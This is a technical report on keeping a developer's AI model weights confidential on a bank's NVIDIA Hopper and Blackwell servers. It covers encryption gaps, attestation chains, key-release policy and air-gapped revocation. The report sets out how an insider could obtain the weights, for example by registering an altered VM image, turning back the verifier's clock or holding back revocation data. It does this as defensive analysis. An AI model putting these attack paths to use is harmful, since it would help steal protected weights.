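NVIDIA's initialization vectors (IVs) have 96 bits, which allows about 8 × 10²⁸ values, and loading the model uses fewer than a million. Even so, NVIDIA (2024) listed running out of IVs as a known issue that would crash the application. Only part of the 96 bits may count upward.

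A key also becomes weaker after encrypting a very large amount of data, so the software should replace it from time to time. NVIDIA's documents conflict on whether it does. The H100 whitepaper and the updated version of *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) state that replacement is automatic. But the February 2024 release notes list the feature as missing, and NVIDIA's August 2025 notes say that Blackwell GPUs do not yet support it. The release notes are the better guide because they describe specific software. They warn that someone with full control of the host could record ciphertext and try to break it, and tell users to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

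The risk seems small for weights, since they cross the link only when the model loads. But it grows as other data is sent under the same keys, and a model that runs for months without a restart sends a lot of data.

### What the host can still read from the GPU

The host needs some access to the GPU to manage it, for example to reset it. It gets this access through registers, small storage locations that software uses to configure and monitor a device. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read and change the registers freely. In confidential mode, a firewall that NVIDIA calls the BAR0 decoupler hides most of them from the host.

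Gu and colleagues tested how much confidential mode hides by acting as the host administrator. Their program read the H100's entire 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, once with confidential mode off and once with it on. Each pass took about 4.2 million reads.

| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
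| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

In their conference slides, the researchers summarize this as the firewall hiding 99.78 percent of control registers, which slightly overstates the finding. Four-fifths of the reads already returned errors with the mode off, so many of those addresses may not hold a register that the host could ever read. The number of non-zero values is a better measure. It fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, which means the firewall removed 99.7 percent of what an administrator could see.

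Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what all of the remaining 1,042 fields contain. They may be harmless status information, and the test gave no sign that any of them exposes weights. But Gu and colleagues consider them a concern and ask NVIDIA to explain what they do and why the host needs them. The test program only read the registers, but an administrator could also try to write to them, which may be dangerous even where reading is harmless.

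Besides the registers, the management controller provides another way to reach the GPU, over a separate connection. NVIDIA's H100 whitepaper warns that this access could be "catastrophic" in the wrong hands. It says that in confidential mode the GPU closes every such path to the customer's data and leaves only anonymous information about the health of the card. The mode also disables JTAG, a standard debugging connection, and the performance counters, from which an attacker might infer what a program is doing. Gu and colleagues did not test these claims in their register scan.

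### Plaintext weights behind the barrier

Corvex says the weights are encrypted once they are in the GPU, but Jain and colleagues say they are not. Asad and Grunseid agree with Corvex and write that the weights stay encrypted the entire time, including in GPU memory.

NVIDIA states in its whitepaper that the memory in the H100's package "is not encrypted", because the company considers it safe from common physical tools such as interposers. NVIDIA also says that the compute engines run unencrypted code on unencrypted data in that memory.

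The confusion may come partly from NVIDIA. Elsewhere in the same whitepaper, it mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which sounds as if both were encrypted. Asad and Grunseid measured the system's speed and took its security as given. They list the PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink as encrypted in confidential mode, but not GPU memory.

The evidence is less direct for the bank's B200s. Nertney and Mandakolathur cover both generations but do not say whether this memory is encrypted. The August 2025 release notes mention memory encryption for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU package. NVIDIA says this card encrypts its exchanges with those chips but makes no such statement about the B200. A developer should assume that weights in a B200's memory are in plaintext.

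Memory encryption mostly protects against someone who taps the wires between the chip and its memory, so the lack of it matters less against an insider who attacks through software. A request from inside the GPU would normally get decrypted data anyway, so the firewalls and the signed firmware stop software attacks, with or without encryption. If one of them failed, the weights behind it would be readable.

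Confidential mode relies on the GPU's package to protect against insiders with physical access. NVIDIA says the mode doesn't cover "sophisticated" physical attacks, but it aims to stop basic ones. Its stated goals include preventing interposers on PCIe and on the CPU's memory from leaking data or code. NVIDIA can do this on PCIe, where it controls the encryption. For the CPU's memory, it depends on Intel and AMD, which exclude such attacks from their guarantees.

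### From one GPU to eight

The bank's model needs at least three GPUs, and NVIDIA's original plan for Hopper would have allowed that. In March 2023, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described a virtual machine with several H100s that would exchange encrypted data over NVLink. A copy engine in one GPU would encrypt the data and write it to an unprotected buffer in another, whose copy engine would decrypt it. But the February 2024 release allowed only one GPU per virtual machine, and NVIDIA warned that adding more would have undefined results.

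For Hopper, NVIDIA then took a different approach, called Protected PCIe, which gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. Protected PCIe still encrypts data moving between the CPU and the GPUs, but not data moving between the GPUs. Gu and colleagues, citing an NVIDIA presentation, say the data between GPUs is left unencrypted for performance reasons.

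With all eight GPUs in the developer's virtual machine, the main remaining risk is that an insider with physical access taps the connections between them. That traffic could include weights if the serving software copies them from one GPU to another.

Blackwell also encrypts NVLink, but the feature arrived in stages. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed a mode with up to eight Blackwell GPUs among those NVIDIA "currently supports". But according to the release notes from the same month, a temporary limit allowed only one B200 per virtual machine. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had run models on eight B200s with NVLink encryption on, in a server with two Intel processors, much like the bank's.

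| Configuration | GPUs per virtual machine | Traffic between CPU and GPU | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, February 2024 release | 1 | encrypted | none |
| Hopper with Protected PCIe, August 2025 release | 8 | encrypted | plaintext |
| B200, August 2025 release | 1 | encrypted | none |
| B200, tests of June 2026 | up to 8 | encrypted | encrypted |

A developer can't tell from the chip's name which of these protections a customer's server has. Whether eight B200s can run a large model confidentially depends on the driver and firmware the bank has installed.

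### Direct access without a staging buffer

All four configurations still use a staging buffer, so the driver's programmers have to decide, for each kind of data, whether to encrypt it before it goes into shared memory. Gu and colleagues point out that this makes it easier to leave something unprotected by mistake.

Trusted I/O is the planned replacement. It lets a virtual machine accept the GPU as a trusted device, after which the GPU can read and write the machine's private memory directly. It combines three standards. SPDM lets the GPU prove its identity, TDISP governs how a device joins and leaves the virtual machine's trusted area, and IDE encrypts traffic on the PCIe link. The hardware then protects both control messages and data, so the driver doesn't have to separate them.

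The CPU has to support this protection too. Intel's version is called TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. In both, a trusted component on the CPU's side checks the GPU's identity and firmware and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision on whether to accept the GPU. On Intel systems, packets from an accepted device are marked as trusted. AMD's hardware keeps a table of each device's security status and uses it to control access to memory.

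Trusted I/O requires the virtual machine to trust the GPU more than it does now. With a staging buffer, a compromised GPU can reach only the memory that the virtual machine has chosen to share, but trusted I/O could let it read private memory, which may hold the disk key and the bank's own data.

NVIDIA's documents are unclear about whether customers can use the alternative to staging buffers yet. In their whitepaper, Nertney and Mandakolathur present it as an option for Blackwell GPUs with a compatible CPU and supported firmware and drivers, but later describe it as something for "the future". Gu and colleagues found from the notes for driver version 590 that both Hopper and Blackwell supported only staging buffers. They add that Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, with more support planned for later versions. In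 June 2026, Asad and Grunseid's B200s still used staging buffers with driver version 595.

As of mid-2026, Blackwell chips supported trusted I/O, but these tests had not found it in use. To use it, the bank would need a CPU, firmware, an operating system and a driver that all support it, and any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU would have to pass the encrypted traffic through.

The findings on Hopper and Blackwell may not hold for the Vera Rubin rack, which uses different GPUs and CPUs. A developer planning to put weights on that rack would need to check its memory, links and register firewall.

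## How encrypted weights are unlocked only for a verified machine

A developer that withholds the decryption key until the bank's server has passed attestation needs a way to check the evidence and deliver the key. NVIDIA describes one in *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, a reference architecture last updated in June 2026. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a similar design and gives more detail on how it can fail.

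### Two keys for one file

On its own premises, the developer generates a random 32-byte data key and uses it to encrypt the 400-gigabyte file of weights. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, the wrapping key. The wrapping key stays in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request but doesn't let anyone copy them out. This is called envelope encryption. The developer can now store the encrypted file and the wrapped data key on the bank's disk, and an administrator who copies both still can't read the weights.

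With a second key, the HSM only has to unwrap 32 bytes, and the virtual machine decrypts the 400 gigabytes of weights. To replace the wrapping key, the developer re-encrypts only the data key, not the large file. Replacing the wrapping key doesn't help if someone has already copied the data key, which still decrypts every old copy of the file.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, with a key management system a thief needs permission under the system's policy rather than knowledge of the key. So the weights are only as safe as the policy and the people who can edit it.

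### The virtual machine the bank has to boot

The developer also builds the disk image of the virtual machine that will receive the key. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* limits the image to the software that serves the model, a program that collects attestation evidence, GPU libraries and a few supporting parts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the host can read and reverse-engineer the image, so it must not contain the decryption key.

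When the virtual machine starts, the CPU measures the first code it loads, and each stage then measures the next. The developer computes the expected hashes in advance and registers them as reference values. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires the key to stay locked if anyone changes the virtual firmware, the kernel, the disk image or even the number of virtual processors.

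These checks can't catch malicious code that was already in the image when the developer computed the hashes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore consider the build environment a very attractive target. They cite a 2016 conference talk showing that tools for building protected programs came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have added malware to them.

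One remedy is a reproducible build, which always produces exactly the same file from the same source code. A second team can then rebuild the image and compare the results. If the developer shares the code, the bank can do this too.

### From start-up to readable weights

With the encrypted file and the image on the bank's server, the unlocking goes as follows:

1. The bank's administrator puts the eight GPUs in confidential mode and starts the developer's virtual machine.
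2. Software in the virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys. The private key stays in memory that the host can't read.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The virtual machine collects a signed report from the CPU and one from each GPU, all containing the nonce or a value computed from it. The CPU's report also covers the temporary public key.
5. The verifier checks the signatures and the nonce, compares the measurements with the reference values, and makes sure that no certificate has been revoked.
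6. The key broker checks the verifier's result against the developer's release policy. If everything is in order, it has the HSM unwrap the data key.
7. The broker encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it to the virtual machine.
8. The virtual machine recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the file and sends the weights to the GPUs over the encrypted path.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an administrator could record a GPU's report while confidential mode was on, turn the mode off and submit the old report, which would still have a valid signature.

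The CPU's signed report also covers the virtual machine's public key, so the broker can detect if the administrator substitutes another one. Otherwise, the administrator could start an approved virtual machine and forward its genuine reports with their own public key attached. The broker would then encrypt the data key for the administrator.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes the same binding in a network of machines run by people who don't trust one another. Its key broker releases a disk key that only the attested virtual machine can use. The network also repeats the attestation while the machine runs. This can reveal a later change, but it can't take back a key the machine already has.

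The developer has the same problem if it wants to end the bank's access. NVIDIA's tests require that decryption fail at start-up once the developer disables the key, but a virtual machine that is already running can keep using the weights in its memory until it restarts.

### What the GPU's report contains

The verifier has no prior record of the bank's GPUs, so it relies on certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular device or organization. Gu and colleagues intercepted this exchange on an H100 and found a chain of five:

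- The attestation certificate vouches for the key that signs the GPU's reports.
- The device identity certificate vouches for the identity key fused into the chip.
- The provisioner certificate belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signed the device identity certificate.
- The model certificate connects the provisioner to the root.
- The root certificate is NVIDIA's own and signs itself.

The GPU supplies the first two certificates in the chain, and the driver supplies the rest. A malicious driver could supply a false root certificate and a matching chain, so the verifier discards the driver's copy of the root and uses one it already has.

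The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key, not with its fused key. At start-up it derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so changing the measured firmware changes the key. It then uses the fused key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. *GPU Claims*, NVIDIA's list of the results its verification tools return, includes a check that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report.

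The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those two versions and compares them with the records. If the B200 uses the same format, the bank's eight GPUs produce 512 records.

NVIDIA publishes the reference values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests. The IETF, which develops internet standards, documents the download service on its wiki. A list there from April 2025 has separate entries for individual driver and VBIOS releases.

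The manifests have their own certificates, which can expire. In a sample result that Intel (2026) published for two Blackwell GPUs, the certificates for the VBIOS and driver manifests expire in October and December 2027, while those for the GPUs last until the year 9999. If NVIDIA doesn't renew the manifests' certificates, an unchanged server could start failing its checks.

NVIDIA can also revoke a certificate early, for example after learning that someone has extracted a GPU's key. The verifier checks for revocation by querying NVIDIA's Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service. Each query has its own nonce so that an administrator who controls the network can't save a favorable answer and replay it after NVIDIA has revoked the certificate.

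### What happens after the GPU passes

Gu and colleagues found that once all the checks succeed, the user can put the GPU into a ready state. Asad and Grunseid describe a stricter design, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. But Gu and colleagues observed the H100 and its driver agreeing on those keys earlier, while the GPU was still starting up.

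The ready state therefore mainly keeps the virtual machine from using an unverified GPU by accident. It gives a remote developer no control over the GPU, so the developer relies on withholding the data key instead.

### The driver that the GPU does not check

The "driver" entry in NVIDIA's reference values is easy to misread. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that the GPU still passed verification after they changed the driver's kernel module, the part that runs inside the operating system.

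According to a forum reply, the reference values cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." A forum thread is weaker evidence than a specification, but the explanation fits Gu and colleagues' findings, since the GPU signs the report and has no independent view of the virtual machine's memory.

An altered kernel driver could leak the session keys to the host while the GPU's report remained correct. The developer therefore has to detect the change through the CPU's report, which covers the virtual machine's image, including the driver installed in it. Intel warns that attesting the GPU alone isn't a complete solution.

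### What the release policy has to check

The release policy turns the reports into a decision about the key. Each omission gives the bank's administrator a different opening:

| Check | Where the evidence comes from | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine image and launch settings | CPU report | The host boots its own image, which receives the key and copies out the weights |
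| CPU firmware version | CPU report | The host runs an old version with a known flaw in its memory protection |
| GPU driver and VBIOS | CPU report for the kernel driver, GPU reports for the firmware | The host uses a driver that leaks session keys, or old GPU firmware with a known flaw |
| Revocation | Chip makers' certificate services | A device still passes after its signing key has leaked |
| Freshness | Nonce in the reports | The host submits a GPU report from before it changed the settings |
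| Confidential mode on, developer-tools mode excluded | GPU reports | The weights enter a GPU whose memory the host may be able to read |
| Machine identity | Unique identifiers of the CPU and GPUs | Any genuine machine passes, including one in a building the developer never approved |

A policy that checks only for an overall pass is too weak. Intel recommends using one field, which summarizes the results for all the GPUs in a request, as the main pass-or-fail check. But a GPU can pass with old firmware if NVIDIA still publishes valid reference values for it. The April 2025 list included driver 535.104.05, which is older than both versions Gu and colleagues tested. The developer therefore has to set its own minimum versions. For AMD servers, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies version 1.55 or later of the SEV-SNP firmware.

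NVIDIA's results include a separate warning if a certificate authority has put a certificate on hold, which is a temporary kind of revocation. The developer has to decide whether to release the key in that case, and refusing is safer.

Checking the GPU's mode also requires care because NVIDIA's list has fields for secure boot and for whether debugging is enabled, but none named for confidential mode. According to NVIDIA's release notes, attestation fails in developer-tools mode, so the measurements may already reveal the setting. A developer can test this by requesting a harmless test key with the GPU in each wrong mode. NVIDIA's acceptance tests include a GPU outside the required mode, for which the launch, attestation or key release should fail.

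A genuine server can still be the wrong machine, which makes the identity check easy to overlook. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has the key broker confirm the requester's identity, but doesn't list an unknown server among the verifier's reasons for rejection. NVIDIA's attestation results include a unique identifier for each GPU, so the developer could register the bank's eight GPUs and refuse any others, and would need to do the same for the CPUs. These lists make it harder to use another machine, although an insider with physical access may still be able to forge or borrow an attestation.

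### An approved image with a way in

A virtual machine can pass every check in the table and still expose the weights if the bank's administrator can log in to it. Memory encryption stops the hypervisor from reading the virtual machine's memory, but someone with a root account inside the virtual machine can read the same plaintext that the model's software uses. If the developer left that account in the image, the measurements still match and the broker releases the key.

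NVIDIA therefore requires the developer to disable SSH, the usual tool for remote login, and every other interactive login. The developer must also disable debuggers and memory dumps because they can copy a running program's memory. NVIDIA allows emergency access only with separate approval, and its tests require that such access not expose the model or its keys.

Even if the disk image contains no login, the host may be able to add one during start-up. Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* describes this weakness in a live service run by Venice. An audit found that someone might be able to add an SSH key for the root account, and the attestation wouldn't show whether anyone had. The service also built some of its code at start-up instead of running a fixed, measured program. To avoid this weakness, a developer has to measure or reject any settings that come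 from outside the virtual machine.

Ordinary software can leak secrets too. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can see plaintext weights to be inside the attested boundary. A backup program or monitoring tool that the bank wants to install could break this rule, even if it isn't meant to access the weights.

Some systems are also designed to protect secrets from administrators who already have access inside the virtual machine. *EnclaveX* (2026) gives secrets only to individual programs that have passed their own attestation, and it disables memory dumps in the virtual machine's kernel.

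### Who runs the verifier

NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service compares GPU reports with NVIDIA's reference values. This is convenient, and the developer already has to trust NVIDIA's chips. But the service checks only the GPU evidence, so the developer needs another verifier for the CPU's report, which covers the virtual machine's image.

Intel Trust Authority combines the CPU and GPU checks. It checks the CPU's report, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, and returns a single signed result for up to eight GPUs, enough for the bank's server. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel returns no result and the model can't start. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier that doesn't send the evidence to NVIDIA, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status.

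An outside verifier is another party that the developer has to trust. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Intel Trust Authority, along with the CPU and GPU hardware, among the things its confidentiality guarantee depends on. Anyone who could make the service sign a false result might obtain the key without breaking into the bank's server.

The developer can avoid this by running its own verifier, which also makes it easier to enforce its minimum versions and list of machines. The developer would still depend on the chip makers for reference values and revocation data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that checking attestations correctly can be difficult and has security pitfalls. A mistake could easily go unnoticed, because a verifier that doesn't check the nonce still approves every legitimate request. It is therefore more useful to test the verifier with requests it should reject than with requests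 it should approve.

If the bank runs the verifier, it can change the program to approve every report, so the signatures from the CPU and GPUs would not protect the developer. The verifier could instead run inside the virtual machine, as in the H100 system that Gu and colleagues studied. That is reasonable for checking the GPU, provided that someone independent of the bank checks the CPU's report to confirm that the verifier is unmodified.

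### The broker's administrator holds the weights

NVIDIA calls theft by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for model providers. Yet in its reference architecture, the developer places the keys and the release policy in a key management system on the customer's premises, so the protection depends on who administers that system.

Suppose the bank's administrator can register the verifier's reference values. The administrator copies the developer's virtual machine, adds a login account and registers the new image's hash. When the altered virtual machine starts, the CPU and GPUs work as designed and report accurately what they are running. The verifier finds a match, the broker releases the data key, and the administrator logs in and copies the 400 gigabytes of weights.

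The HSM stops the administrator from copying the wrapping key, but it can't stop them from obtaining the data key, because it unwraps that key for any request the policy allows. The administrator might also read the data key from the broker's memory after the HSM has unwrapped it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a similar attack in the cloud. An attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud can find the encrypted weights in storage and identify the key that protects them. The attacker can then get permission to decrypt the weights with one edit to the key's policy. Protecting the virtual machine does little to stop this, because the attacker never needs to enter it.

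NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* puts a "key-release authority" in charge of the reference values, the policy and the HSM. By default, this authority does not administer the host. The document states that the design does not protect against a compromised administrator of attestation or key release, or against physical attacks.

NVIDIA doesn't maintain this separation everywhere. In a version of its *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers, the confidential computing supplier and the platform operator register the reference values. The bank would be the platform operator here, so it could register its own image unless the developer had to approve each value.

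NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses Fortanix software for both verification and key management. It gives the developer control of the policy for the model's key and the customer control of the infrastructure and its availability. This division is right in principle, but if the key manager runs on the customer's servers, it also has to be protected from the customer's administrators.

NVIDIA says it validated the Fortanix setup on a Dell server with AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, which differs from the bank's server. The documents list expected results for hostile cases such as an altered image, but don't report any attempt to take over the key manager.

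The simplest fix is for the developer to run the verifier and the key broker on its own machines. The bank's server would then contact the developer whenever it reloaded the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key management system offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. Legitimate restarts may then have to wait for someone to bring the key system online.

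Another option is to run the key management system inside a TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this is effectively necessary to meet the security standards that the research organization RAND sets out in a report for its two highest levels, which cover attacks by capable states. But some confidential virtual machines have no safe place to keep a key after they shut down, so the system may have to run continuously or recover the key another way.

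A developer can also divide the key among several services. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a design in which no single service can reconstruct the key, and each releases its share only to software that has passed attestation. A dishonest administrator at the bank could then not obtain the key alone. The services need separate administrators for this to work, because anyone who could change the policy on enough of them could still collect the shares and rebuild the key.

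## Verifying machines and releasing keys in an air-gapped facility

An air-gapped facility has no network connection to the outside, so a server there cannot send its attestation to the developer or receive a decryption key in reply. If the bank moves its server into such a facility, either the whole exchange must take place inside the building or someone must carry the messages in and out.

NVIDIA's standard software does not work in an air-gapped facility without changes. One user ran NVIDIA's local GPU verifier on an air-gapped server with Intel TDX and an H200 GPU, and the attestation failed because a revocation check timed out. The verifier compares the measurements on the customer's machine, but according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, it still gets reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA's cloud services.

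A developer faces four problems when verifying the server offline. Someone has to carry certificates and reference values into the building. The revocation data starts to go out of date as soon as it's downloaded. The verifier needs a clock that the host can't turn back to check how old that data is. Someone also has to hold the decryption key, because the server can't connect to the developer's key broker.

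### Carrying in certificates and reference values

The bank's own staff can carry these files because the chip makers sign them. An administrator can still delay or lose the files, but if they forge or alter a certificate or reference value, the signature check will fail as long as the verifier already has the makers' root certificates.

Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* gives a procedure for servers with AMD processors. Anjuna sells confidential computing software, and its verifier normally downloads the certificates from AMD. Without a connection, staff do the following:

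1. On the air-gapped server, they generate a descriptor, a file that identifies exactly which certificates the server needs.
2. On a connected machine, they use the descriptor to fetch those certificates from AMD.
3. They copy the certificates back and install them on the air-gapped server.

One of the certificates belongs to the individual processor, and the others link it to AMD's root key. When the confidential software starts, it sends the certificates to the verifier with the attestation report, so the verifier doesn't have to download anything. AMD also ties the processor's certificate to the processor's firmware version, so staff would have to repeat the procedure after some firmware updates.

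The bank's server has Intel processors, which normally use a local cache of verification data even at connected sites. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains that Intel's terms forbid production systems from requesting this data on demand, so every operator has to store a copy. Intel provides an open-source caching program. One cache can serve many machines, and the computer it runs on doesn't need to support TDX. Intel also lets anyone verify a CPU's report and decide what to check, so the developer can supply its own verifier instead of using Intel Trust Authority, which is an online service.

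An air-gapped site has to run the cache in offline mode. In the "lazy" mode that Intel's *Cache Management Flows* describes, the cache fetches data from Intel when a machine requests it, which requires internet access while the virtual machines are running.

Someone also has to register the server with Intel before it can produce a verifiable attestation. A tool on the server collects the platform manifest, a file that describes the server's processors and contains their shared keys, encrypted for Intel's registration service. Staff can carry this file to a connected machine and bring back the resulting certificate. They have to register the server again after replacing a processor, wiping the memory chip that stores the shared keys, or installing security updates to some of the platform's firmware. A failed processor could therefore keep the model offline until someone has made the trip,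 even if the bank has a spare.

The verifier needs NVIDIA's reference values for the GPUs. *IETF's NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* shows that users can download each manifest separately. If all eight GPUs have the same driver and start-up firmware, two manifests cover them. NVIDIA's download service reports when it last updated a manifest but not how long a cache may keep it, so the developer has to set a limit.

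NVIDIA also has a product, Trust Outpost, that caches reference values and OCSP revocation data on site. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for air-gapped systems, among others. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

According to NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*, subscribers can download Trust Outpost's source code as well as the packaged program. A developer could therefore inspect the code and build its own copy instead of relying on one that the bank installed. But Trust Outpost uses an account key to log in to NVIDIA's attestation services, which it can't reach from an air-gapped facility. NVIDIA covers the configuration in a separate deployment guide. Before relying on the product, a developer would need to confirm that staff can refresh the cache from physical media and find out how.

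### Revocation data goes out of date

A signature on a revocation list proves who issued the list and that nobody has changed it, but not that it is the latest version. An administrator can therefore keep using revoked firmware by not bringing the newer list into the facility.

Anjuna's verifier limits this by rejecting a list if AMD's root key didn't sign it, if its number is lower than the stored list's, or if the date for its next update has passed. Without a current list, attestation fails. An administrator therefore can't replace a newer list with an old one, but can still hold back new lists until the stored one expires.

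A shorter lifetime limits the delay but requires more frequent deliveries. By default, Anjuna's verifier discards a list after 24 hours, so with monthly deliveries the server could pass attestation only on the first day after each delivery. Anjuna tells offline customers either to turn this limit off and rely on AMD's expiry date, or to choose a limit they can meet.

Intel's verification data currently expires 30 days after download, so monthly deliveries aren't quite frequent enough. If staff download and deliver the data on the first of each month, July's data expires on 31 July and the next delivery arrives on 1 August. A running model isn't affected, but a server that restarts in the gap can't get its key. The same gap would occur in every 31-day month. Deliveries every three weeks would avoid it and leave some time for a late courier.

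NVIDIA requires attestation to fail if verification data is missing or expired, and includes this in its acceptance tests. Operators may want to bypass this rule when a delivery of the data is late, and Anjuna provides an emergency override that suspends revocation checking. The developer would have to keep the override away from the bank's administrators, who could otherwise use it to get revoked firmware approved.

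Jaiswal (2026), writing for Fortanix in *How Can Enterprises Deploy Proprietary AI Models On-Premises Without Exposing Enterprise Data*, takes the stricter position that there should be no fallback, manual override or exception process. This is safer for the weights, but a missed delivery could then keep the bank's model offline for weeks.

NVIDIA's revocation data is harder to cache than a revocation list, because the nonce that prevents replay of OCSP responses also prevents the use of responses stored in advance.

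In Intel's sample result for Blackwell, each GPU has a nonce check for each of three certificate chains: the GPU's own, the driver manifest's and the start-up firmware manifest's. Eight GPUs would have 24 of these checks, and ordinary stored answers would fail them all. To use stored answers, the developer would have to drop the nonce requirement and accept answers up to a certain age. Trust Outpost might avoid this by signing new answers itself, but the developer would then have to trust whoever controlled its signing key. In its two pages on Trust Outpost, NVIDIA doesn't explain which method the product uses.

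NVIDIA's documents also differ on who owns the cache. *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* puts it among the key-release services, which belong to the confidential computing supplier and the key-release authority. But NVIDIA's configuration template also lists it under networks and storage, which belong to the platform operator and its security team. At the bank, the operator and security team would be the host's own employees. Their control of the cache may be acceptable if the verifier enforces the expiry dates, because they could then delay a revocation only until the stored data expired.

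### A clock that the host can't turn back

An expiry date is useful only if the verifier has the correct date. A virtual machine often gets the date from its host when it starts, then corrects it from a time server on the network. In an air-gapped facility, the bank controls both. An administrator who set the clock back to 15 July at every restart could keep the verifier accepting July's revocation list for years.

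This problem has received less attention from vendors than the certificates have. Anjuna's procedure compares lists with their expiry dates but doesn't specify where the verifier should get the time. A developer has several partial remedies:

- **A minimum date.** The verifier can refuse any date earlier than the issue date of the newest signed file it has stored. The administrator can then stop the clock but can't move it back past the last delivery. This fails if the administrator can restore an old copy of the verifier's disk, so the minimum date has to be in storage that the host can't roll back.
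- **A counter in the processor.** This can measure how long a machine has been running, if the hypervisor can't alter it. It doesn't give the date after a restart.
- **A clock in the developer's own hardware.** The clock would have its own battery inside a tamper-resistant module. An ordinary quartz clock might drift by some minutes a year, which hardly matters for data that lasts 30 days. The administrator could still try to tamper with the module or let its battery run out, so the module should stop releasing keys if it loses the time.
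- **A signed date from outside.** The verifier generates a nonce, a courier takes it to the developer, and the developer signs it together with the current date. The reply can't be older than the nonce. It is out of date by the length of the return trip, but the verifier can allow for that.

The developer's own clock seems the most practical of these for a server that has to restart without outside help. The signed date is useful for setting the clock again after a fault.

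### How long a revoked machine can keep its key

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose NVIDIA revokes a GPU firmware version on day 0 because it has a flaw that exposes GPU memory. A courier delivers new data to the facility every 30 days, and staff download it two days before each delivery. The broker verifies the server only when the server restarts, which happens every 90 days.

In the worst case, NVIDIA revokes the firmware just after staff have downloaded the data for a delivery, so that delivery doesn't include the revocation. Staff download the next set of data on day 30, and it reaches the verifier on day 32. If the server restarts just before then, it passes verification and gets the key for another 90 days, until day 122.

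The longest time is *m* + *p* + *r* days, where *m* is the number of days between deliveries, *p* the number between download and delivery, and *r* the number between restarts. If the bank withholds deliveries, the longest time is the lifetime of the stored data plus *r*. The next table changes one part of the example at a time, except where it lists two changes.

| Change to the example | Calculation | Longest time with the key |
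|---|---|---|
| None | 30 + 2 + 90 | 122 days |
| Deliveries every week | 7 + 2 + 90 | 99 days |
| Verification every week, with the key erased on failure | 30 + 2 + 7 | 39 days |
| Bank holds back deliveries, and stored data expires after 60 days | 60 + 90 | 150 days |
| Bank holds back deliveries and controls the verifier's clock | none | no limit |
| Bank never restarts the server | none | no limit |

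A connected site with the same restart schedule would have a maximum delay of 90 days, so the air gap adds only 32 days. More frequent verification reduces the delay much more than more frequent deliveries do.

Because the developer can't rely on the bank to restart the server on time, it could build a time limit into the virtual machine's image, so that the software erases the weights and the key unless the broker renews its approval every week. The bank can't remove the limit without changing the image's measurement. This also depends on a clock, but a counter of elapsed time is enough because the software only has to track the time since the last approval.

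If the flaw lets an administrator read GPU memory, one successful attempt gives them the weights permanently, and a time limit cannot undo that. They may also be able to stop the erasure. The 122 days are better understood as the time available to develop and use an attack. Bank employees can read about the revocation at home that evening, while the server in the facility still passes its checks.

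A revocation also affects an honest bank. When the server restarts on day 122, it fails attestation, and the model stays offline until staff install new firmware. The delivery with the revocation should also contain the replacement firmware and its reference values, so that the bank doesn't have to wait for a second delivery.

### Where to keep the key

NVIDIA's reference architecture already keeps the developer's keys on the customer's premises. In separate draft documentation, NVIDIA specifies that the verifier and key broker belong in "a trusted environment". At a connected site, that could be the developer's own data center, but in an air-gapped facility both have to run on the host's property.

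Jaiswal claims that the keys stay "exclusively in the model provider's custody", in a Fortanix security module that the customer's operator can neither access nor influence. At an air-gapped site, the module would have to be in the customer's building. The model provider might be the only party with the credentials to administer it, but the customer would control its power supply and physical access to it. Jaiswal also says that the chip makers' remote attestation services validate the hardware. An air-gapped site couldn't reach those services, so Fortanix would need a local substitute.

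The developer can arrange custody in at least four ways. The comparison is based on how each one works, because no published trial of them with AI weights has been identified.

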